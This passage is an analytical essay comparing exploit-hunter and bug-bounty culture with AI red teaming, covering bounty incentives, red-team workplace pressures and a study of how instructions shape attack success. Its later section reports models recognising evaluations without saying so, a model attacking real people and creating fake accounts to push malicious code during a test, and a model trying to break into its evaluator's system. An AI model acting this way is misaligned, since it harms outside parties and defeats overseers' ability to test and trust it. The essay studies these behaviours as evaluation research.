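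She could instead publish a general description of the attack, how often it worked on each model and how each company responded, and give the exact wording only to researchers she has reason to trust. This would embarrass B without giving everybody the attack, and is probably her best choice. But most readers couldn't test the attack themselves. They would have to trust her or somebody who had seen the prompt, and they would be less likely to believe an unknown student than a professor.

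## How hackers became professionals, and what payment changed

A company that ignores a stranger's report of a flaw may listen to somebody it pays, but it can also tell that person to stop looking. Many hackers began to face this trade-off around 2000, when companies that had called them criminals started to offer them jobs.

### Becoming respectable

Goerzen and Coleman credit the change to hackers who, during the 1990s, published flaws openly on Bugtraq and elsewhere and worked on their public image.

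Publishing brought hackers into conversation with people who might otherwise have avoided them. Contributors to Bugtraq gradually came to be seen as "security researchers", whether they had learned the subject at a university or by breaking into computers. Some hackers gave up their pseudonyms, including one who was already planning a career in the industry and wanted credit for the work.

Hackers also called themselves white, black or grey hats, depending on how far they were willing to work within the law. White hats looked for flaws to get them fixed, and talked to the companies that made the software. Black hats wrote and used exploits whether or not the law allowed it. Grey hats placed themselves in between. They might release a tool that criminals could use, but they said they did so to force companies to fix the flaw.

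The labels let nervous employers hire hackers without appearing to hire criminals. But they described intentions, and anyone could claim to be a white hat. Coleman's summary of the talk *Security by Spectacle* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) describes how a select group of hackers popularised the term "grey hat" while courting journalists, releasing sensational tools and attacking Microsoft in public.

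### The campaign against Microsoft

By 1997, discussion of Windows NT, which Microsoft sold as a more secure alternative to Unix, took up so much of the Bugtraq mailing list that a consultant named Russ Cooper started a separate list for it. That summer, a hacker named Al Walker described a series of problems with Microsoft's products at the Black Hat conference. Paul Leach, the company's director of NT architecture, interrupted from the audience to say that Walker was wrong about an encryption mechanism. Walker asked him to wait for the questions, but Leach soon interrupted again, and Walker skipped to a later part of his talk.

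A few days later, Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with Walker, Peiter Zatko and a third critic, Yobie Benjamin. Benjamin thought the dinner was a good first effort. Zatko believed somebody had forced the Microsoft people to come, and said that after seven minutes he had been about to walk out. Microsoft's marketing director for NT then told a trade newspaper that hackers "do a service".

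Zatko's group, the L0pht, resumed its attack within weeks by sending several mailing lists a long message called "Windows NT rantings from the L0pht". It mixed insults with technical details of L0phtCrack, the group's tool for recovering Windows passwords. Another member, Chris Wysopal, told SecurityWeek that L0phtCrack had started as a proof of concept, a bare command-line program to show how easily the passwords could be cracked. In Wired's *Beyond HOPE Hacks into Big Time*, Zatko said that an exploit with an easy interface and a good name would get into the press, which the group loved because Microsoft hated it.

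Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let people with little skill, including thieves, take control of Windows computers with or without the owners' consent. Software companies often dismissed reported flaws as theoretical, and the L0pht's slogan promised to "make the theoretical practical", as Goerzen and Coleman recall in *Hacking Security*. Working exploits had always persuaded other hackers, but a point-and-click tool could also persuade journalists, who could try it on an office computer and write about the result.

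The L0pht did its research on its own computers, which made the work easier to present as a public service. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times' *Hacking Ain't What It Used to Be* described hackers as protecting the public from Microsoft and other software makers.

In 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security firm that boasted of employing hackers. Microsoft later hired Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake and belonged to the Boston hacker scene. She started BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers into the company. A member of the L0pht told Goerzen and Coleman that Microsoft's new policy was "If you can't beat them, hire them".

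It is hard to know how much of this the hackers achieved by themselves. The dotcom boom and then the attacks of 11 September 2001 created enormous demand for security experts. Goerzen and Coleman argue that without the campaigns of the 1990s, hackers might not have counted as credible experts when that demand arrived. They rely partly on interviews with people who have an interest in believing that their own efforts mattered. But Adam Shostack, who was present for much of it, wrote on his blog that Goerzen and Coleman had captured the history very well. Demand also doesn't by itself explain why companies chose people they had recently blamed for their problems.

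Some hackers refused to join the security professionals. In the early 2000s, members of the anti-security movement encouraged one another to break into white hats' computers, and did it so often that the professionals began to treat getting hacked as a rite of passage.

The jobs that followed reward different things. A bounty pays for each flaw a company accepts, a consultancy sells a few days of testing and a report, and an AI red team usually works for a salary or a fee.

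### Bounties pay by the piece

The early browser maker Netscape offered $500 bug bounties in the mid-1990s. According to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, a typical payment in early 2022 was around $250, although Apple advertised a maximum of $1 million. Hack the Pentagon, the US government's first bounty programme, paid $75,000 for 138 reports in 2016, or about $540 each. The security researcher Matt Tait said he had never heard of anybody leaving a cybersecurity job to hunt bounties full time for the money.

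Ellis and Stevens call bounty hunting piecework. Hunters help secure a company's products without the job security or access of its own security staff, and the conditions for payment vary greatly between companies. A badly designed programme can let a company keep releasing unfinished software while a global pool of workers with little job security finds the bugs. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty, told Popular Science that organisations should learn to investigate and fix flaws before paying strangers to report more.

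*Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) examines what hunters care about. The researchers first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work. They reduced the answers to 54 factors, asked 159 hunters to rate each one, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they estimated a "worth" for each factor. If two factors have worths a and b, the chance that a hunter prefers the first is a/(a + b).

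Among the benefits of bounty hunting, money had a worth of 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would prefer money to learning only about 53 percent of the time. Reputation had a worth of 0.048, so a hunter would prefer money to reputation about 80 percent of the time. Only free merchandise and similar rewards ranked below reputation.

This counts against the idea that hackers look for flaws mainly to win recognition, at least when they hunt bounties. But the survey defined reputation as things like earning points on a platform and building a following, and people may not like to admit that they want either. Reputation can also lead to money. Five interviewees said it got them invitations to private programmes, which usually pay better, and nine said companies don't take hunters seriously without it.

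The pay was modest for most of them. Of the 115 people in the larger survey who reported their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned $75,000 or more. Most hunted for less than 20 hours a week. Some interviewees kept another job because they couldn't rely on the income, and one described going for weeks without finding anything as "the dark side of the whole story". Fourteen of the 24 interviewees valued the flexible hours.

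The hunters' biggest complaint was that companies answered slowly or not at all, followed by lower rewards than they expected. Five interviewees suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. A hunter can ask the platform to mediate, but four interviewees thought platforms favoured the companies, which are their paying customers. One interviewee said that frustration with a programme made it more tempting to exploit a flaw they had found.

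The people who answer the reports have their own complaints. Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 managers of bounty programmes for *The platformization of cybersecurity*. One called the volume of irrelevant reports the worst problem. Many came from people who had run an automatic scanner and sent in whatever it printed, even before the surge of AI-written reports in 2026. One manager's whole team takes a conflict-resolution course created by a former FBI hostage negotiator, because people shout at them all day.

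Even a valid report can take a long time to resolve. The manager has to find out which team owns the faulty product, and that team may deny that the flaw matters or say it belongs to somebody else. One manager compared the conversation to telling people "they have an ugly baby". Another had to fight the company's own developers for a 90-day limit on repairs. Some of the silence that hunters complain about probably comes from arguments inside the company that they can't see.

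### Why hunters rush to new programmes

Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied public bounty programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017). They found that once a hunter has reported a few flaws in a programme, the chance of finding another falls faster than the rewards rise. The hunter therefore does better by moving to a new programme, where the easy flaws have not yet been reported.

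A calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. A hunter's expected pay per hour is the chance of finding a flaw, times the chance of being the first to report it, times the reward, divided by the hours spent. A hunter can find a shallow flaw with a quick, familiar check, such as changing the number in a web address to see another customer's invoice. Finding a deep flaw might take weeks of learning how several parts of a product work together. The $250 in the table is the typical payment from 2022, and the other figures are invented.

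| Search | Hours | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of being first | Reward | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow flaw, new programme | 4 | 50% | 80% | $250 | $25 |
| Shallow flaw, old programme | 4 | 10% | 50% | $250 | $3 |
| Deep flaw, unfamiliar product | 80 | 20% | 90% | $5,000 | $11 |
| Deep flaw, familiar product | 80 | 50% | 90% | $5,000 | $28 |

The deep flaw pays twenty times as much, but a hunter who doesn't know the product would still earn less than half as much per hour looking for it. The company would have to offer about $11,100 to match the $25 an hour from quick searches. Someone who spends 80 hours looking for the deep flaw also has an 82 percent chance of earning nothing, while a hunter who spends that time on twenty quick searches in new programmes would earn $2,000 on average and almost certainly earn something.

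This calculation does not include how much harm a flaw could do. A risk that criminals would use the deep flaw to steal every customer's records would affect the search only if the company raised the reward to reflect it.

Many of the hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed seem to reason this way. Twelve preferred newer programmes, mainly because they expected more flaws to remain. One looked for programmes that paid nothing, because flaws were easy to find there. Copying a published attack is one of the easiest ways to search for flaws, and another hunter said that after somebody publishes one, "everyone will be trying to score the same issue on different programs".

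But six hunters preferred older programmes, partly because experienced managers handle reports better. One hunter stayed with a programme that didn't pay especially well because knowing the product let them find more bugs. The last row of the table shows why staying can be sensible. Some of the managers Plantin and Hurel interviewed encouraged hunters to stay by teaching them how a complicated product worked or by inviting the best ones into private programmes.

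Pay also keeps hunters from looking in some places. When they chose between programmes, scope mattered more to them than any other factor, including the reward. Most interviewees wanted it to be wide. One pointed out that real attackers have no scope and just "hit the target". Two hunters said they might keep quiet about a possible flaw to avoid an argument over whether it was in scope. Some managers pay for useful reports outside the scope, but hunters can't count on that.

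There is some evidence that people in different positions find different kinds of flaw. A study of the Chromium and Firefox bounty programmes found significant differences between the types of flaw that outside hunters discovered, those that the browsers' own security teams discovered and those that attackers used. The researchers concluded that bounties usefully complement internal teams, but that programmes should give hunters more incentive to look for the kinds of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit. Skill and access, as well as pay, may explain some of the difference.

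### Consultants and the organisations they test

A penetration tester gets the same fee whether or not the test finds anything, so the tester has less reason to skip a dull check. But time is limited, and in a job of five to ten days, an 80-hour search for one deep flaw would leave everything else untested.

De Paoli and Johnstone (2023), in *A qualitative study of penetration testers and what they can tell us*, asked what a test can reveal about an organisation as well as its computers. They borrowed a theory from criminology, in which a crime becomes possible when an offender meets a suitable target that nobody capable is guarding, and treated the tester as the offender. Testers told them that many weaknesses came from what an organisation had built up over the years, including systems that people had forgotten or stopped maintaining. The testers planned their work but often ended up improvising,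 which makes sense if nobody had a record of some of the weakest systems.

Suppose a tester breaks into a company through an old server that once ran a competition for customers. The company can switch the server off in a minute, but the server was still running because the person responsible for it had left and nobody had taken over. Unless the company finds out which other systems nobody is responsible for, the next tester will probably get in through one of them. The tester may point this out in the report, but a consultant can't usually make a client reorganise itself.

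In *Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017), Andreas Poller and colleagues followed a software group after consultants had run such a test on its product, reported the flaws and trained the programmers. The programmers took the flaws seriously and worked on them, but security didn't become a lasting part of their routine. Management organised the work around new features, and security wasn't a feature anybody could show to a customer.

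One group can't show how common this is, but Plantin and Hurel's managers had similar trouble with hurried product teams. Roger Schell complained in the 1970s that people repaired holes without changing how they designed systems. A company that buys a test every year and fixes whatever is in the report is likewise repairing holes without changing its habits.

### AI red teams at work

People on an AI red team could in principle spend weeks on a subtle failure, since they don't depend on finding something every few hours. Several of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China worked for people who didn't want to hear about large problems. Some of the study's counts cover only 15 of its 17 interviewees.

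Timing caused much of the trouble. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four said it could start just before release. By then, any serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay. On the fifth day, one tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

Another tester worked on an AI system for predicting the weather. The red team got it to produce entertaining reports of made-up disasters, which managers at first thought they could use to promote the product. But the team had also found a way into the underlying system and paused the weather sensors connected to it, and the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

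Both testers worked for outside firms contracted to do red teaming. Hiring an outside firm evidently doesn't make testing independent if the people who want the product released can still cancel the test.

Some employers tested only what a regulator might punish. An expert who worked on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat those terms. A harmful answer that used none of them would have passed. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, since regulators were then unlikely to single it out.

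A manager told the expert on the government chatbot to use his imagination and avoid published attacks, because the engineers would have fixed those. A red team is supposed to check assumptions like this one. Hackers have long admired novelty, but here the manager required it, which left the known attacks untested.

The testers often had little power to object. On one government project, a red team of six junior people faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers in this position can find a serious flaw and still fail to convince others that it matters.

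The work can also be distressing. One woman said her team had originally assigned mostly men to test whether a model would produce pornography. Some of them found that the work affected their private lives and left or moved to other work. Managers, who thought women were more stable and less likely to quit, gradually gave the job to women. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, but interviewees commonly complained about a lack of support. Most companies offered no formal psychological help, and one tester said people had to look after their own mental health.

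*When Testing AI Tests Us* explains why the strain of red-teaming may differ from that of content moderation. Moderators judge harmful material that somebody else has produced, while a red-teamer often has to play a person who wants the material and keep the conversation going until the model provides it. Pendse and colleagues compare this with the work of actors, therapists and conflict photographers as well as moderators, and suggest adapting the ways those professions protect people. These comparisons can't show how many red-teamers are suffering. Better support might also improve the testing by helping to keep experienced people, who take unwritten skills with them when they leave.

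Traditional red teams often show that an organisation's ordinary routines have made it vulnerable, as De Paoli and Johnstone's penetration testers did. Singh and colleagues want AI red teams to examine the conditions in which a company builds its model as well as the model's answers. Participants in Ren and colleagues' study described many problems with those conditions that an attack success rate wouldn't show, including late testing and managers who wanted the defenders to win.

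Singh and colleagues also ask whether public red-teaming events treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. The events teach people how models fail, but they also give companies a lot of testing.

### Paid by the company under test

Anyone could check an exploit posted to Bugtraq, but a bounty hunter has to convince the company that made the product. The company then decides how serious the flaw is and how much to pay. Sixteen of the 24 hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed had disagreed with a company's decision. Some of the hunters were surely wrong, but a company saves money and avoids embarrassment by calling a flaw minor. It can do this even more easily when the reported flaw is an AI model's answer, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

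Payment has nevertheless brought gains. It lets people who can't afford to work for nothing spend time finding flaws, and it makes much of that work legal. Employees and invited hunters can learn things about a product that outsiders have to guess. They may also have better ways to get a flaw fixed. The L0pht could only embarrass Microsoft, while a manager in Plantin and Hurel's study holds product teams to agreed deadlines and takes old, unrepaired flaws to the company's board.

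Goerzen and Coleman think many hackers lost their "oppositional edge" when they joined the industry. They worry especially about harms that come from how a company makes money. For instance, a social network that earns more when people stay longer may promote harmful posts because those posts hold attention. Someone on its security team could see this problem clearly, but the company doesn't pay them to fix it.

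The three kinds of work create different degrees of dependence. A hunter who dislikes how one company treats reports can move to another programme the same day. A consultant who annoys a client may lose that client, and a salaried tester who annoys an employer may lose a job. The people with the best access therefore tend to risk the most by using it, which is a good reason to keep some testers whom the company doesn't pay. The university researchers in Ren and colleagues' study could take their findings straight to regulators, which company testers largely avoided doing.

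Companies can reduce the pressure on their own staff as well. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early, when a design is still easy to change and a finding doesn't threaten a release date. It would probably also help if the red team reported to someone who isn't responsible for that date, and if the company wrote down beforehand which results would delay a release.

An outside rule can have a similar effect. One woman in the study tested an app that let people try on clothes and make-up virtually, and her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The app's first results didn't meet Apple's requirements for its App Store. She said this put everyone under a lot of pressure, but it also meant the director couldn't release the app there simply by overruling the testers.

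## How far the comparison holds

Prizes and employers influence how exploit hunters work, and probably what they find. To conclude that AI red teams will therefore miss the same sorts of failure, one has to accept three premises:

1. The way people set up and reward a search shapes what it finds.
2. AI red teams share enough of the culture of security to set up and reward their searches in much the same way.
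3. AI models are enough like ordinary software that the same habits will leave the same kinds of gap.

The conclusion needs all three, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Instructions and results

The most direct experiment on the first premise appeared in November 2026 in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. For the paper, Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used attacks written by people and 190 used attacks written by software. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, definitions of harm, time allowed and rewards. One exercise told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

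The researchers then took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, and the most detailed was about making a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each of the resulting 45 sets and tried them on five openly available models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a response that another model could judge.

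| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, detailed 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it material to work with, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. An example gives the attacker something to imitate, but a definition may point a model to what it is supposed to refuse.

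On psychological harm, the attacker did best with the most detailed instructions, but on physical harm and loss of autonomy it did worse as the detail increased. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, broad instructions about physical harm worked 13.9 percent of the time and more detailed ones about 5 percent, apparently because naming the harm set off refusals. An organiser who asked only about the poison would have seen a reassuringly low success rate and missed the vaguer requests that worked more often.

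A typical change in the kind of harm named multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, enough to raise a 17 percent success rate to about 20 percent. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds by about 1.31, enough to raise the same rate to about 21 percent. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model, though neither effect was very large. The four properties in the table explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the researchers' statistical model.

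The findings about examples and definitions are less certain than those about detail. The researchers varied the detail themselves, but each of the five original texts either had examples or didn't, so something else about the texts with examples may explain the difference. A stronger AI attacker succeeded more often, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

A bigger limitation is that the attackers were all AI models, so the experiment couldn't test the effects of pay, reputation or colleagues' approval, even though incentives are one of the 13 dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that framing a task changes the results of a search, but it isn't evidence about human culture. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't replace studies of people. An experienced tester might ignore a poor brief and follow a hunch. Others might stick to it more closely than a program would,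 like the four testers at a Chinese social media company who discussed nothing beyond their list of keywords.

The best evidence on the effect of rewards still comes from bug bounties, where pay draws many hunters to programmes with easy flaws. The evidence for the first premise is therefore good on instructions and fair on pay. There is very little evidence on admiration from other hackers, because nobody has separated its effect from that of hackers' other motives.

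### Whose culture is it?

Some of the most useful evidence on the second premise comes from the debate over what AI red teaming should become. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating it as a branch of cyber red teaming. An AI product is mostly ordinary software with a model inside, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. Someone who wants the customer records behind a company's chatbot may find it easier to steal an employee's password than to write a jailbreak, and a team that tests only the model would miss that risk.

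Sinha and colleagues also think AI testers can learn much from security. Cyber red teams and their clients agree on written rules of engagement, which specify the limits of a test and what will happen to the results. The teams build a profile of a realistic attacker before choosing their attacks, and they share well-maintained tools. They adapted to the internet and then to cloud computing, so Sinha and colleagues expect them to adapt to AI too.

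People on the other side of this debate want separate bounties and disclosure centres for AI because they worry that borrowing from security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem or a software problem. That is a good answer when there is an attacker, but it doesn't apply when a model harms somebody in ordinary use, since nobody is looking for the easiest weakness to exploit.

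Their own evidence suggests that the two groups don't yet share much of a culture. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, which found that the groups work mostly independently and have their own conferences and resources. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Every AI paper did, but none described the stage before a test when the team and its host agree on goals and limits. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, though, and an AI company's own red team may agree on these things without writing about it.

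*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, argues that AI red teams have narrowed the idea they borrowed. Security red teams may attack computers, test a building's locks or try to fool its staff. Military red teams had a still broader role. Israeli intelligence failed to prepare for the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and afterwards set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. The US Army later taught officers to argue against their own side's plans in the same way. Such a team can conclude that a plan is a bad idea, while a team given a finished chatbot can usually only identify faults in it.

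Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming much earlier, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system goes out of use. They object to treating red teaming as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. However, they blame security as well as AI for making it purely adversarial, which suggests that the practice had already narrowed somewhat before AI testers took up the term.

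If both papers are right, AI red teams have copied some parts of security work more than others. They picked up the habit of breaking something and showing the result, which is easy to copy because anyone can see it in a contest or a social media post, but less of the planning, reporting and routine checking that take up most of a penetration tester's week. Their culture is therefore closer to that of bounty hunters and contest players than to that of penetration testers, even though the task itself looks more like a penetration test.

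Many people who test AI for safety also belong to a community with its own culture. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces this community to overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in risks that could destroy humanity. It examines four places where members form and spread their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

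One imagined path into AI safety begins with an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. She takes a job at a technology company building language models, and in her spare time reads safety research posted on the community's forums. An exploit hunter is more likely to have started by reading write-ups, entering capture-the-flag contests and reporting a first bug.

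These two newcomers will probably learn to trust different kinds of evidence. Hackers want to see an exploit work, but nobody can demonstrate a forecast about a system that doesn't exist yet. People who are used to arguing about such forecasts may be readier to look for a failure they can't yet demonstrate, such as a model that conceals its aims, but slower to notice a mundane harm that is already happening. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out the "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on present harms and includes other people who test AI. The clearest overlap with hackers is the prize competition.

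Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in doing so shed academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. Checking one another's work ought to be one of those strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on making AI systems safe, three of them on red teaming and safety evaluation. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

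This looks very different from hackers running one another's exploits. But the test was harsh, because a paper announcing a new result can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and calls the exercise a pilot for a larger study. With a sample of only ten papers, the true share could be as high as 28 percent.

Navaie argues more broadly that machine learning researchers have learned to show what a system can do, usually by reporting a better average score on a public benchmark, whereas safety researchers have to show what a system won't do, even under pressure. Roger Schell had the same problem with his tiger teams. Many AI red-teamers come from machine learning, and the attack success rate is much more like a benchmark score than a penetration tester's report. AI testers' fondness for rankings may therefore come as much from machine learning's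 leaderboards as from hackers' scoreboards.

Disciplines also disagree about whether studying people counts as safety research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers across disciplines agreed that research with human subjects provides valuable evidence, but those with a technical background tended to value it less and worked with other disciplines less often. One interviewee complained of "this obsession with a single metric". Limited money, time and access to participants also made such research harder.

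Bo and colleagues note that red teaming involves people but treats them as parts of the evaluation pipeline. The person typing the attack supplies data, and nobody studies how the model's answers affect users. They compare this with earlier work on explaining AI decisions. Researchers built tools assuming that explanations would help people work with AI, but later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on it too much. A red team can't discover a problem like this overreliance by reading the model's answers.

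The survey recruited mainly through one conference, and its interviewees were probably more interested in human research than most, so the true divide may be wider. Either way, the survey gives a reason, unrelated to hackers, to expect gaps. The second premise holds well for public contests, jailbreak communities and testers trained by security companies, but only partly for doctoral students and safety researchers. Predictions about those two groups should also draw on the habits of machine learning and the AI safety community.

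### Varying answers and lasting flaws

Even testers with identical habits could get different results if their targets behaved differently. A conventional program usually does the same thing given the same input in the same state, while a language model may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth. But ordinary software can be unpredictable too, and an attack that depends on timing, like the one on Multics, may need several tries. Unpredictability alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it does mean that testers need to measure how often a failure occurs as well as show that it can.

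Explaining the failure is harder. Sinha and colleagues point out that common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check what a user has typed into a form. Once someone finds the mistake, programmers can look for it elsewhere. But a model's failure may come from something in its training data that shows up only in a rare situation, and its developers may not be able to explain it. Security testers have some experience of this, since they sometimes attack programs whose code they can't read, but the program's maker can usually read the code and find the cause.

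Many AI flaws also have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier mistake one object for another, for more than a decade and have made little progress in protecting classifiers from them. Security has a few similar problems. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, has an insecure design but is too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage these problems by patching against known attacks, making new ones harder and adding other defences around the weak part.

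Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They would also record a class of flaw separately from each attack that uses it, as security databases do. Fifty wordings of one jailbreak would then count as examples of a single weakness.

In software bug bounties, repairs remove the easy flaws, and hunters move on to new programmes. If an AI developer can't remove a class of jailbreak, contestants can keep winning with new variations on it and have less reason to try anything unfamiliar. The search could then become even narrower than in a software bounty. But Gray Swan found that models became much harder to break between 2024 and 2026, so developers can evidently make such attacks rarer without eliminating them. How quickly contestants turn to new kinds of failure probably depends on how well those partial repairs work.

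### Models that suspect a test

Some AI models may be able to detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, which a password system can't do. This is the most serious problem for the third premise.

On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, also gives this figure.

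A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and the figure's meaning depends on how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it has the thought in 90 percent of ordinary jobs, it can barely tell tests from real work, and most real users will also get the behavior it shows when suspicious. If it has the thought in only 5 percent of them, the testers have been watching a suspicious model, while nearly all users will deal with an unsuspicious one.

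More testing of the same kind would not help much in the second case. The model would work without this suspicion in only about 20 of 500 test runs. If it misbehaved in 5 percent of such runs, there would be about a 36 percent chance that it misbehaved in none of the 20.

Testers can't always identify those runs either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions.

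A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the behaviour changed. The kind of change matters because a model that double-checks its arithmetic when it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that hides a plan.

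The usual fear is that a model will behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a safety testing organisation, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests might appear harmless until its release. An incident at AISI in July 2026 showed that a model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested.

AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, which was AISI's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created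 fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The capture-the-flag format may have contributed, since players in these contests expect everything they encounter to be part of the game.

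Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary could make the same mistake in real use. The advice is less helpful for interpreting good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. If two expert organisations can't agree on this, a reader can't safely treat a clean result as evidence of improvement.

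A model may also act on the test itself. In another cybersecurity evaluation, AISI accidentally set a challenge that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Security testers have dealt with targets who might suspect a test, but those targets were people. Companies keep red-team exercises secret from their own defenders because guards and analysts behave differently when they know about a test. Sinha and colleagues suggest another parallel in the insider threat, where an employee with legitimate access works against the organisation. Both parallels support sensible precautions, such as making tests resemble ordinary work and limiting what any one agent can access. But the studies of exploit hunters mostly concern people attacking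 software with no awareness of them, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI testers will mistake a model's caution during a test for its normal behaviour.

### Which inferences survive

The comparison is strongest for public contests and bounties for breaking AI models. Contestants are rewarded in much the same way as exploit hunters, so they will probably also favour breaking a model quickly over slow measurement. The differences between models and ordinary software don't weaken the comparison much, because the bias comes from what the organisers pay for.

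The comparison also suggests that a red team whose members all learned from published jailbreaks is likely to overlook failures that don't resemble those jailbreaks. But nobody has yet compared what AI testers with different training find in the same model.

Schell's warning against trusting a tiger team's failure applies even more strongly to AI. A team may fail because it lacks skill, but also because of how its instructions were worded or because the model treated the attack as a test. The attack success rate would not necessarily reveal either of the last two causes.

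Predictions that rely on repairs don't carry over so well, because an AI developer often can't be sure that it has fixed anything.

Inferences about the large AI companies' safety teams are the weakest. Some members come from security, but others come from machine learning or the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, and researchers have barely been able to observe any of them at work. The teams may be good at imagining a deceptive model, which few exploit hunters had reason to do, but still overlook a harm they could discover only by studying the model's users.

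## How AI red-team communities are likely to change

Software bug bounties changed abruptly in 2026, when large numbers of bounty hunters began using AI to find flaws and write reports. Some of the companies that run these bounties also pay people to attack AI models, so their response to the change is a useful guide to how AI red-teaming may change. The five forecasts below run to the end of 2028, and their percentages are rough judgements.

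### A flood of reports

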